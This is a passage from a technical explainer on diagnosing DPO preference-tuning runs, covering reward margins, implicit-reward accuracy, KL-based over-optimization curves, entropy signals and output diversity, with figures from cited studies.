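| Stored poor answer (rejected) | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| All other good answers | 0.780 | 0.386 |
| All other poor answers | 0.200 | 0.600 |

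The policy gives a good answer 40% of the time, down from 79%, even though the chosen response has become more likely. At a beta of 0.1, the reward margin still rises from 0 to 0.18 and the loss still falls from 0.693 to 0.608.

Sampling the pairs from the starting model reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the policy moves away from that model during training. Zhang and Ranganath show that the mismatch can persist even with fresh samples throughout, as in online training. The DPO loss measures how well the implicit rewards predict raters' choices, so it can improve without the win rate rising. Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing checkpoints by something other than loss, such as win rate. Their result doesn't establish how often loss and win rate disagree. It also covers only preference data, so it is not a reason to skip a mathematics or refusal test.

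In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), Razin, Lin and colleagues report a more extreme gap between reward accuracy and output quality. They trained Pythia-1B on pairs of routes through a graph, where the chosen route visited every point once and returned to its start (a Hamiltonian cycle) and the rejected one did not. The implicit reward was higher for the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, but when asked to write a route, the model never produced a correct one, even for graphs in the training set.

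This can happen because a margin requires only a relative change in probability. For a margin of 1 at a beta of 0.1, the total probability of correct answers need not rise by more than a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. If the reference model produces a correct answer once in 10^20 attempts, the policy will still almost never produce one after an increase of that size.

### Accuracy depends on wording

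Held-out accuracy can also be misleading because it can depend on the exact words of the responses. Razin and colleagues trained four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, using four hand-written responses of each type. Accuracy was perfect on those responses, even with new prompts, but about 2% on paraphrases, which means the models nearly always ranked the paraphrases in the wrong order.

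They attribute this to competition between next-token probabilities. Raising the probability of one word after a given context lowers the probability of other words that could follow, including its synonyms. By contrast, an explicit reward model, which scores a response from the network's hidden state, ranked every paraphrase correctly.

The effect was much milder on real chat data. Across six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback, average accuracy was:

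| Test pairs | Implicit reward | Explicit reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out UltraFeedback | 64.6% | 75.2% |
| The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 60.2% | 66.5% |
| Mathematics and code | 72.0% | 62.1% |

The implicit reward did better on mathematics and code, so it isn't worse on every task. The first row is the most useful for monitoring. A held-out accuracy of about 65% on UltraFeedback is ordinary for models of this size and doesn't by itself indicate a failed run.

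### When accuracy and win rate agree

Ranking accuracy and win rate can rise together early in training and then diverge. Chen and colleagues tracked Pythia-2.8B through one pass of DPO, using GPT-4 to judge 500 responses to training prompts. Both measures rose while the weights were close to their starting values. As the weights moved further away, accuracy continued to rise but win rate fell. Test loss was still falling at that point, so an ordinary check for overfitting would have missed this decline.

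In a second experiment, they varied the strength of the reference term in the loss and found that accuracy and win rate moved together more closely when the reference model had more influence. They suggest that pushing the margin far beyond this region damages writing ability that the model acquired in pretraining, but they don't test that explanation. Both win-rate experiments used one model and one dataset, and distance in weights doesn't provide an alarm threshold that would apply to other models. Zhang and Ranganath also cite later work by Rafailov and colleagues that found little correlation between accuracy and win rate.

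### Overfitting alarms that fail

An obvious alarm would stop the run when training accuracy approaches 100%. It would have stopped Zephyr-7B too early. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, trained Mistral 7B with DPO on UltraFeedback and saw perfect training accuracy after one epoch. They continued for two more and obtained their strongest model:

| DPO epochs after one epoch of supervised fine-tuning | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
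|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| 3 | 7.34 | 90.6% |

GPT-4 judged both benchmarks and had also rated the training responses. Tunstall and colleagues note that it favours verbose answers and models distilled from it, so part of the gain may be style. They also found that longer DPO training did make the model worse when it followed more than one epoch of supervised fine-tuning. A model with perfect training accuracy could therefore have improved or got worse.

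Stopping at the lowest evaluation loss on held-out pairs has a similar flaw. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) reports DPO runs in which win rate improved as evaluation loss rose, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss was not the best one. Loss can rise even when the model orders every pair the same way as before. Suppose 70% of held-out pairs have a margin of +1 and 30% have −1, which gives an average loss of 0.61. If every margin triples, accuracy is still 70%, but the average loss rises to 0.95 because the loss increases far more on each incorrectly ordered pair than it falls on each correctly ordered one.

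The broadest recent test is *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), a sweep over settings for Qwen3 models of several sizes. Validation loss agreed with some benchmarks but had a weak or negative relation to others. The loss changes with beta, which could explain part of the mismatch, but agreement was still not consistently strong when learning rates were compared at a fixed beta. Training reward accuracy was informative for the two smallest models but did not consistently rank settings for the larger ones, so a rule that worked on a small model may not hold for a larger one.

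Papers use different metrics to select checkpoints. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the share of held-out pairs with a positive margin, which requires no generation. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) selects its DPO checkpoints by task accuracy on a development set. Its evidence against using loss comes from supervised fine-tuning, where evaluation loss was lowest near step 600 in three runs, but two of them had their best task scores at step 1,396.

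Accuracy is the right criterion when users need the model to rank responses. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), where the finished model scores responses, DPO raised Ministral-8B's accuracy on one legal test set from 56.8% to 72.7%.

### The same margin with different side effects

*Gradient-Gated DPO* measures effects outside the preference pair. It compares several losses on Pythia-410M, trained for five epochs on about 5,000 HH-RLHF pairs. Its method, Gate-DPO, reduces the gradient on a rejected response that is already unlikely. The figures below are changes in log-probability from the supervised starting model, in nats. TRL multiplies these changes by beta, so at a beta of 0.1 its log would show a margin gain of 14.45 as about 1.4.

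| Method | Margin | Chosen responses | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Gate-DPO, whole-response average | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, least likely tokens | +8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

DPO had a clearly larger reward margin than both gated versions, but it made the chosen responses much less likely. IPO and the first gated version had identical margins but quite different effects on everything else. Under DPO, the log-probability of the model's top choices also rose by 5.85 nats. This is the squeezing effect, in which probability taken from rejected responses moves to outputs that were already likely.

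The fall in the probability of unrelated text is harder to interpret because that category includes randomly shuffled words, to which a good model should assign a low probability, as well as answers to other prompts and unrelated sentences. The −27.55 shows that DPO changed the probabilities of much more text than the stored pairs, but not that the model lost anything useful.

The change in chosen log-probability also varies widely. With DPO on HH-RLHF, it fell by 6.24 nats in Qwen1.5-7B and by 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, it rose by 1.13 in LLaMA-7B. For Pythia-410M, the paper reports a DPO baseline of −11.90, but a sensitivity test that it describes as having the same training budget gives −4.84. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

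Evidence that gating improves the text is weak. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 preferred the gated models 52.0 to 68.7% of the time, but each of these rates comes from only 30 prompts, so chance alone could move it by 9 points or more. The judges chose the response closer in meaning to a reference answer, which may not be the better-written one. In one case DPO won with a response that repeated "flat" more than 50 times. The paper reports frequent repetition loops from both DPO and Gate-DPO at this scale and attributes them to the small training budget.

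### Rejected-response probability as a possible monitor

To decide when to weaken the push, Gate-DPO calculates how unlikely the rejected response has become. One version uses the geometric mean of its token probabilities:

s = exp(log-probability of the rejected response / number of tokens)

The other takes the 10th percentile of the token probabilities, which can reveal a group of very unlikely tokens that the average hides. The method then multiplies the rejected log-ratio by a gate,

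g = σ(50 · (s − τ))

with the threshold τ at 0.10 for the mean and 0.005 for the percentile. Well above the threshold, g is close to 1 and the loss is ordinary DPO. Far below it, g falls to 0.7% in the first version but never below 44% in the second. Gating also slows the growth of the margin that enters the loss, so the pair keeps more of its weight and the chosen response continues to receive a useful gradient.

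The same statistic could be monitored during an ordinary DPO run, since it needs no generated text and training already computes the token probabilities. If the rejected response in the earlier worked pair has 150 tokens, its mean token probability falls from 0.25 to 0.18 as its log-probability goes from −210 to −260 nats. It would reach the 0.10 threshold at about −345 nats. A developer could log the share of rejected responses below the threshold and compare it with the share at the start of training, because text from another model may already be unlikely then.

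*Gradient-Gated DPO* suggests using the share of gated examples as a diagnostic for new models and datasets, but it doesn't test whether that share rises before the text gets worse. In Pythia-410M at the default thresholds, the gate was active on about 40% of examples with the mean and 47% with the percentile, but these figures are not alarm levels. The percentile can also miss very local damage. In a 150-token response, about 15 tokens lie below it, so a collapse in three of them may hardly move it.

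### Faults the standard metrics can catch

The standard metrics are better at finding broken runs than at ranking working ones.

**A wrong reference model** shows up at the first step. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), which studies an iterative and partly online method, points out that if the reference is the starting checkpoint, every margin under the DPO loss is zero at the first update. Both rewards should then be zero and the loss should be 0.693, apart from rounding and any dropout. A different value suggests that the run loaded the wrong checkpoint or formatted the prompts differently for the two models. The check doesn't apply if the developer deliberately chose a different reference.

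**Swapped labels** don't show up in the training curves if the whole dataset is reversed, because the policy learns the reversed order and accuracy climbs as usual. A few hundred held-out pairs with hand-checked labels will reveal the error, since accuracy on them should fall below 50%. These pairs should come from the same source as the training data, because a change in wording could also lower accuracy this way, as it did in the paraphrase experiment.

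**A run that isn't learning** has a margin near zero and a loss that stays around 0.693. Its accuracy can still be high, because even a margin of 0.001 counts as correct. Likely causes include a very low learning rate, frozen parameters, and a length limit that cuts off the part where the two responses differ.

**An excessive learning rate** can push the training loss above its starting value of 0.693 or make the margin grow much faster than in an earlier good run with the same data and beta. Tang's worst run had the highest learning rate and the widest margin of the three, although its lower beta and longer training may have contributed. A loss that ends below 0.693 doesn't prove the rate is safe, as the refusal experiment by Razin, Malladi and colleagues showed.

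## What does distance from the reference model predict?

Distance from the reference model helps to predict quality within one training setup, but not across setups. As a policy moves away from its reference, its win rate usually rises, peaks and then falls. The usual measure of distance is reverse KL. Its value at the peak depends on the method, the model and the data, so a limit copied from someone else's run is of little use for a new one.

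### Measuring reverse KL

With responses y drawn from the policy π, reverse KL is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average of [ log π(y) − log π_ref(y) ]

An offline log doesn't contain this average, because the current policy didn't write the stored responses.

The standard solution is a Monte Carlo estimate, which replaces the full average with an average over a random sample:

1. The current policy answers a fixed set of held-out prompts, sampling at temperature 1. A lower temperature would draw answers from a narrower distribution than the one being scored.
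2. Both models score each answer, which gives one log-ratio per answer.
3. The mean of these log-ratios is the estimate.

Measuring the tuned model's distance from the reference model requires no labels, judge or reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) used 256 prompts and a limit of 512 tokens per answer. At those settings, one measurement takes at most about 131,000 generated tokens, plus a scoring pass through both models.

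The standard error of the KL estimate is the standard deviation of the log-ratios divided by the square root of the number of answers. If the log-ratios have a standard deviation of 20 nats, 256 answers give a standard error of 1.25 nats, which is small enough to detect a rise from 10 to 20 nats but not one from 10 to 11. Single log-ratios can be negative, and so can the mean of a small sample, although the true KL never is.

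Part of this noise comes from which token the policy draws at each position. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces it by using both models' full next-token distributions, which the models compute anyway. Suppose the policy gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference gives each 0.5. The simple estimate adds 0.59 nats if the policy draws the more likely token and subtracts 1.61 if it draws the other. The improved estimate adds the exact average, 0.37 nats, in both cases.

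Total KL also grows with answer length, because it sums over tokens. A policy that starts writing longer answers can have a higher total even if its KL per token hasn't changed, so it helps to log both.

### The over-optimization curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, coined the term over-optimization for further training that improves the training objective while lowering real quality. They studied online reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. Later work applied their curve of quality against distance from the reference model to offline preference optimization, which they had not studied.

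Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for the human raters. Smaller proxy reward models learned from its labels, and Gao and colleagues then optimized GPT-3 policies against the proxies. The gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d as the square root of the reverse KL, and a and b as fitted constants, the gold score followed

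best-of-n: d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to about 6 nats, and it then successfully predicted results up to 10 nats.

Setting the slope to zero gives the peak, which is at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. The second expression is very sensitive to errors in the fit. If a/b is 2.5, the peak is at a KL divergence of 20 nats, but if it is 2.7, the peak is at 30. Predicting the peak from an early stretch of the curve would therefore require very accurate measurements.

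### The same curve in offline training

Rafailov and colleagues looked for this pattern in offline training. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on summaries of Reddit posts, then trained them on 92,000 preference pairs. They trained each model with DPO, IPO and the hinge loss SLiC at seven values of beta, for a total of 63 one-epoch runs. GPT-4 Turbo compared the resulting summaries with those in the dataset.

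Lowering beta widens the KL budget, which is the distance from the reference model that a run is allowed. With all three losses, widening the budget raised the win rate up to a point and then lowered it. Most runs with wide budgets also reached their best win rate after about a quarter of the data, then got worse as KL kept rising.

That is very early. Rafailov and colleagues used a batch size of 128, so an epoch lasts about 720 steps and its first quarter ends near step 180. This point comes only 30 steps after the learning rate finished warming up and long before TRL's first default checkpoint. The timing is approximate because they evaluated only four intermediate checkpoints per run.

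The loss and the model size both changed the curve. DPO and SLiC behaved similarly, while IPO generally stayed closer to the reference at the same beta and over-optimized less. The 1B model moved much further than the larger ones and got worse almost immediately. With IPO, the 6.9B model showed little or no over-optimization. DPO and SLiC runs with Gemma2-2B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data showed similar trends, so the hump also occurs outside Pythia and summarization.

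The reinforcement learning formula, with win rate in place of the gold score, fitted these results well. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in the square root of KL fitted about as well as the formula, so the results support the claim that win rate rises and then falls as KL grows more strongly than they support this particular formula.

#### Accuracy, likelihood and length in the same runs

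These experiments also tested several signals that are easier to compute. Reward accuracy and training loss had little or no relation to win rate under DPO and SLiC. Under IPO, accuracy had a weak positive relation to win rate, but only because larger models had both higher accuracy and better summaries. Among models of the same size, accuracy did not predict win rate.

The chosen log-probability did better. The identity in *From r to Q* allowed its average fall on held-out pairs to serve as an estimate of forward KL. Win rate again rose and then declined as the square root of that fall increased, so the log-probability was already falling while the model improved and fell further during over-optimization. The held-out chosen reward can therefore stand in roughly for a KL measurement, without extra computation, if the chosen responses resemble the reference model's own output.

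Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of the variation in log-ratios a linear function of response length could explain. Length explained more in smaller models and at tighter KL budgets. They suggest that a policy with limited capacity relies on simple features such as length. But adding a length penalty to the 2.8B model's loss changed the curve; it did not remove over-optimization and may have made it worse.

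#### Newer models peak later

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in larger models, but with a later peak. It applied DPO to supervised fine-tuned versions of Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using UltraFeedback. Win rate against the starting model rose during the first few epochs and then dropped clearly. These runs trained small adapters instead of all the weights, at a learning rate 20 times that of the Pythia runs, so the timing of the peaks is not directly comparable. The later peak still rules out stopping after a quarter of an epoch as a general rule.

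### Why the loss permits a large distance

The DPO loss constrains log-ratios only on the responses in the data, so it does not keep reverse KL small. Coverage is how well those responses represent everything a policy might write. Where coverage is poor, the loss has little control.

A prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. The dataset contains two pairs, one from a rater who preferred A to B and one from a rater who preferred B to A. The average DPO loss is lowest when A and B have equal log-ratios, which here means equal probabilities, whatever the probability of C.

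| Policy | A | B | C | Average loss | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Near solution | almost 0.5 | almost 0.5 | almost 0 | 0.693 | 0.01 |
| Far solution | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 1 | 0.693 | 4.6 |

All three policies fit the data equally well. The far solution almost always answers C, which no rater has seen. Because the reference gives C a probability of 0.01, the policy's reverse KL is close to log(1/0.01), or 4.6. If the reference had given C a probability of 10^−20, the same policy would have a reverse KL of 46. A log of the pairs would show that A and B had lost probability, but not that C had gained it or whether C was a good answer.

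The example shows what the loss allows, but training won't necessarily produce it. If training starts from the reference model, the gradients from the two pairs cancel and the policy doesn't change. In a real network, the policy can still move because updates from other prompts change the same parameters.

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether this happens in an artificial tree small enough to list every path, where a policy chooses one of three actions at each step. They first trained a recurrent network on three example paths, then on a single preference between two of them. Under DPO, IPO and SLiC, at betas of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, training moved substantial probability to a few paths absent from the data. Repeated DPO runs distributed this probability differently. Training on one preference is an extreme case, but real datasets also cover only a tiny part of the possible responses.

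*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result. If the reference model never produces some response, a policy can have infinite reverse KL even when DPO has learned rewards with only a small error on the responses the reference does produce. The proof also uses three responses. The policy gives slightly too little probability to the two that the reference produces, and the rest goes to the third. A real language model gives every token a probability above zero, so its reverse KL stays finite, but it can still be very large.

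Unlike offline training, online reinforcement learning limits how far its best policy can move from the reference model. That policy maximizes reward minus β × KL, so it must score at least as well as the reference model, whose KL is zero. If the learned reward stays between −R and R, the best policy's KL therefore can't exceed 2R/β.

#### Can better coverage or caution help?

Adding more pairs from the same source reduces error slowly. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) proved in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that, in a simplified model, the worst-case error of any offline method shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of pairs. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many pairs, and poor coverage raises the number needed further. An online version of DPO avoids this slow improvement because each round's responses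 come from an improved policy, which makes the next comparisons more informative.

PEPO, the method in the 2026 work on DPO over-optimization, makes the policy more cautious while keeping the dataset fixed. It trains several adapters on separate parts of the data. At each token, it takes the lowest probability that any adapter assigns, then rescales the results. A response that gained probability by accident in one adapter loses most of that gain unless the other adapters also assign the response a high probability.

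The theory behind PEPO compares two measures of coverage. The first is the sum of π(y)²/π_data(y) over responses, where π is the policy the developer wants to reach and π_data is the distribution that produced the data. The second is the largest value of that sum for any policy. If the reference model in the three-response example had generated the data, the sum would be 1.01 for the near solution and 100 for the far one. DPO's guarantee depends on the second measure, so rare responses weaken it even if no one wants them. PEPO's guarantee depends on the first, but the proof covers only finite tables of prompts and responses.

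With two adapters for the 7B models and three for Llama, PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off in the experiments. Too many adapters hurt the 7B models because each adapter saw less data. PEPO also produces several adapters instead of a single checkpoint, so it is unsuitable for a middle stage of training.

### What a low KL can hide

A small average distance doesn't limit how much likelier one response can become, as Song and colleagues and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* point out. Suppose the policy gives a harmful answer once in 100 attempts and the reference model gives it about once in 2.2 million. The answer has become about 22,000 (e^10) times likelier, but it adds only 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 nats to the reverse KL.

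That is far below the sampling error of 1.25 nats in the earlier example. A sample of 256 answers also has an 8% chance of not including the harmful answer. A low KL can't replace reading the samples or testing for specific failures.

### Why no universal KL limit exists

Training methods get different amounts of improvement from the same KL. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers moves a policy only about 6 nats from its starting point, and Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL both to improve and to over-optimize. They advise against using KL to compare how much different methods have optimized. Some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting quality, and a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal.

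Song and colleagues' measurements show the same problem in preference tuning. They compared DPO with HyPO, a partly online method that adds a reverse-KL penalty calculated from fresh samples. The figures are averages over three runs on Reddit summaries, with answers of at most 53 tokens:

| Pythia model | Method | GPT-4 win rate | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
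| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

Within each model size, the model with the lower KL has the higher win rate. This doesn't hold across sizes, because the best model is further from its reference than the smaller DPO model, which has the worst win rate. An alarm set at 45 nats would therefore have stopped the best run and let the worst one continue.

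The evidence that the penalty itself improved quality is moderate. At 1.4B, the 4.3-point gain is less than twice the spread between runs, which was about 2.5 points for each method. At 2.8B, the 6.1-point gain is clearer. Both comparisons came after a full epoch, when DPO may already have passed its peak, so stopping DPO earlier might have closed some of the gap. In Gao and colleagues' online experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping.

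A higher KL can also accompany better results. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reweights the stored pairs to correct for the difference between the policy and the data, and caps the weights. At weak regularization, this method avoided over-optimization and kept KL much lower than other offline methods did. But among the caps tested, the one with the highest win rate, about 92%, also had the highest KL.

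The effect of model size differs between online and offline training. In online training, Gao and colleagues' policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, whereas in offline training the larger Pythia models were less prone to over-optimization. A likely reason is that Gao and colleagues changed the size of the policy but kept the reward model fixed. In DPO the policy also supplies the implicit reward, so changing the policy's size changes the reward too.

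### How the budget grows with data

More preference data should allow a policy to move further before quality falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much further. In their model, each possible response has a random true reward with standard deviation s, and M comparisons reveal something about which responses are better. With a KL budget of K, the average gain in reward is at most

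s · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, extra distance can't raise this ceiling, because the comparisons contain no more information to exploit. The budget should therefore grow like log(pM), which means that doubling the data justifies only 0.69 nats more. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 adds 6.2.

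The test of the data term used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and proxy reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best achievable gain grew very slowly with M, as predicted. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that gain, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M. Log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The growth remained slow when random noise changed a third of the labels.

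The test used best-of-n sampling and reweighted existing samples. It did not train a policy, with DPO or any other method, or use human preferences. It also measured the size of the peak gain, so the advice on K rests mainly on the theory. For an offline run, the result is more useful for judging relative changes than for setting a limit in nats. It suggests that doubling the dataset does not justify doubling the allowed KL.

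A developer can use an earlier run with the same starting model, loss and kind of data to set a KL threshold for later runs. The earlier run needs KL and win rate measured at frequent checkpoints, especially early on. In later runs, the developer can measure only KL and check quality as KL approaches the value where win rate peaked. This works only if the reference model stays fixed, and the model may start to forget other skills before or after win rate peaks. In a 720-step run, measuring KL every 45 steps with 256 prompts takes 16 measurements and at most 2.1 million generated tokens.

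## What do changes in entropy mean?

A rise or fall in entropy doesn't by itself show whether a run is degenerating. Entropy can rise because the policy gives probability to more good continuations or because its text is becoming random, and it can fall because the policy has learned the right answer or settled on a wrong one. In offline training, a rise followed by a fall is a more useful signal because it often coincides with the peak in quality.

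Entropy also provides information that KL divergence does not. In online reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, *ReCo* (2026) reports a final entropy of 0.041 for the standard method, GRPO, and 0.164 for a modified version, although KL stayed on a similar scale in both.

### Computing top-k entropy and top-k mass

Both quantities need only a forward pass over held-out text:

1. Give the policy a prompt and a stored response.
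2. At each position, take the k likeliest next tokens. Their total probability is the top-k mass.
3. Divide each of the k probabilities by that mass, so that they add up to one, and compute −Σ p log₂ p. This is the top-k entropy, in bits.
4. Average both over all positions and responses.

With k at 10, the entropy runs from 0, when one token has everything, to 3.32 bits, when all ten are equally likely.

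Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.80 and the next nine have 0.02 each. The top-10 mass is 0.98, and the entropy of those ten probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1, is 1.27 bits. If the first token falls to 0.35 and the others rise to 0.04 each, the mass drops to 0.71 and the entropy rises to 2.61 bits. Only the mass measures the growth in probability outside the top ten, from 2% to 29%. TRL logs entropy in nats (1 bit is 0.69 nats) and over the whole vocabulary, so its figure combines the spread within the top ten with the shift of probability outside it.

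Entropy differs from the diversity of sampled responses, which is measured by generating several answers to one prompt and comparing them. A policy that spreads probability across synonyms at every position has high entropy but may always give the same answer in different words. The two can still move together. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.89 between entropy and the variety of phrases in responses when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained online with GRPO. That entropy was measured on newly generated text, not on stored responses.

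### Two signals in offline runs

The main offline evidence comes from an October 2024 paper by Shi, Land and colleagues, *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Cohere's instruction-tuned Command R models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, each at six settings. Their data were UltraFeedback and a private set of more than 100,000 pairs that included conversation, code and safety examples.

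One pass through the 62,600 UltraFeedback pairs took about 1,960 steps, and the models were checked every 50 steps. The models answered 433 prompts, and a reward model scored each answer and one from a competitor such as GPT-3.5-Turbo. The logistic function converted the difference between the two scores into a win probability.

Win probability was highest when the likelihood of the chosen response was moderate. For both model sizes, a quadratic curve fit this relation with about 25% less error than a straight line. Wider gaps between the likelihoods of chosen and rejected responses didn't reliably improve performance, and under DPO and IPO, very wide gaps accompanied a decline in performance after about 1,000 steps, halfway through the training pass. Adding a supervised term on the chosen responses made little difference to quality unless it changed their likelihood.

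On two sets of trivia-style questions, by contrast, models with a higher chosen likelihood scored better. Word-overlap scoring favoured short answers. For the location of Dakar, "Senegal" scored 100%, while a correct full sentence scored 8.7%. But the trend remained when GPT-4o judged correctness instead. The likelihood that works best for open-ended writing may therefore be too low for factual questions.

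Shi and colleagues propose two signs that the likelihood has fallen too far:

- **Top-10 entropy rises and then turns down.** Under DPO and IPO, entropy and win probability both rose at first while the chosen likelihood fell. Later, both declined.
- **Top-10 mass shrinks while entropy keeps rising.** Under the hinge loss, probability leaked to tokens outside the top ten as quality declined. Shi and colleagues warn that such a flat distribution can make a model switch languages in the middle of an answer.

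The first sign, entropy and win probability falling together, has broader support. It also appeared in some 35B runs on the private data, while the shrinking mass appeared only in the hinge runs on UltraFeedback.

The harm from having less probability on the top ten tokens also depends on how users sample. Shi and colleagues sampled from the smallest set of tokens holding 75% of the probability. With that rule, a token outside the top ten can appear only at positions where the top ten hold less than 75%. At a temperature of 1 with no cut-off, every token remains possible.

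### The turning point with two tokens

Two possible tokens are enough to reproduce the rise and fall. Training lowers the probability of the token in the chosen response, and the alternative gains what it loses:

| Chosen token | Alternative | Entropy (bits) | Log-probability of chosen token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.47 | −0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | −0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.47 | −2.30 |

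The first and last rows have the same entropy, but the policy strongly favours the chosen token in the first and the alternative in the last. The log-probability of the chosen token distinguishes the two cases.

The same rule holds for any number of outcomes. Entropy rises when likely outcomes lose probability to unlikely ones, and falls when the likely ones gain. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (Li, Im and Li, 2026) states the first case formally, as entropy increasing whenever the log-probabilities of responses and their rates of change have a negative covariance. In the table, the chosen token loses probability throughout, which raises entropy while it is the likelier token and lowers entropy once it isn't.

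A measured entropy curve averages over thousands of positions, which pass their halfway points at different times. The average starts to fall only when the decreases at some positions outweigh the increases at others, and by then the chosen token may no longer be the most likely one at many positions. Whether this harms the text depends on what replaced it. If the replacement is a better word, the fall in entropy accompanies an improvement.

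### A stopping signal more than a warning

Shi and colleagues report that the turns in entropy "often coincide" with those in win probability. Such a turn gives no advance warning, but a developer can use it to decide when to stop and which checkpoint to keep. If the developer takes readings every 50 steps and waits for two successive falls to confirm the turn, the decision can come up to 150 steps after the peak, so the run needs checkpoints saved at the same interval.

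A turn isn't always final, since in some 7B runs on the private data entropy later rose again and win probability recovered with it. Shi and colleagues compared the curves by eye and did not report a false-alarm rate. Their learning rates, 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, were also high for DPO, which may have made the turns sharper than they would be at lower rates.

One proposed rule is to stop training once entropy falls below a threshold. In the two-token example, entropy is as low at the healthy start as at the damaged end, so a threshold that catches the damage would also stop the run at the start. Requiring a rise and then a sustained fall avoids this problem, but that rule can't trigger in a run where entropy never rises.

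Copying their numbers would be risky for two further reasons. They don't state clearly whether they averaged entropy over stored responses or the models' own outputs. They also give the maximum entropy as 1, although their formula, with base-2 logarithms and ten tokens, allows values up to 3.32.

### When a flatter distribution is useful

The early rise in entropy may be part of what DPO is supposed to teach. *Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) argues that following instructions well means balancing many qualities, such as style, helpfulness and safety. Learning this spreads probability over more responses, which lowers the likelihood of those the model first favoured. On this view, likelihood displacement results from a useful spreading of probability.

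To test the idea, they built a variant of DPO that sharpens the distribution by raising the likelihood of the chosen response without raising that of the rejected one. They trained Mistral 7B on two datasets. After training on the first, the sharpened model won 24.0% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, while ordinary DPO won 25.4 to 30.0% at four values of beta. After training on the second, it won 19.6%, within DPO's range of 18.5 to 23.4%. It scored below every DPO run on another instruction benchmark but did better across eight question-answering tests.

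That matches the split between open-ended writing and factual recall in the Command R runs. But the support for the entropy explanation is indirect. Won and colleagues estimated the entropy of the change between the two models, defined as π/π_ref normalized to sum to one, and they mark one estimate as a possible outlier.

### How much diversity DPO removes

Measurements from 2026 show that DPO usually makes sampled answers more alike, but by very different amounts. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers per prompt from successive checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks. They measured how far apart the answers were in meaning, using a separate model that turns each answer into a vector. The changes below are percentages of the base model's diversity:

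| Olmo 3 version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

DPO removed almost six times as much diversity from Instruct as from Think, probably because fine-tuning had already left Think with little diversity, though the two models' preference data also differed. A developer therefore can't call a 20% loss abnormal without knowing how diverse the model was before DPO.

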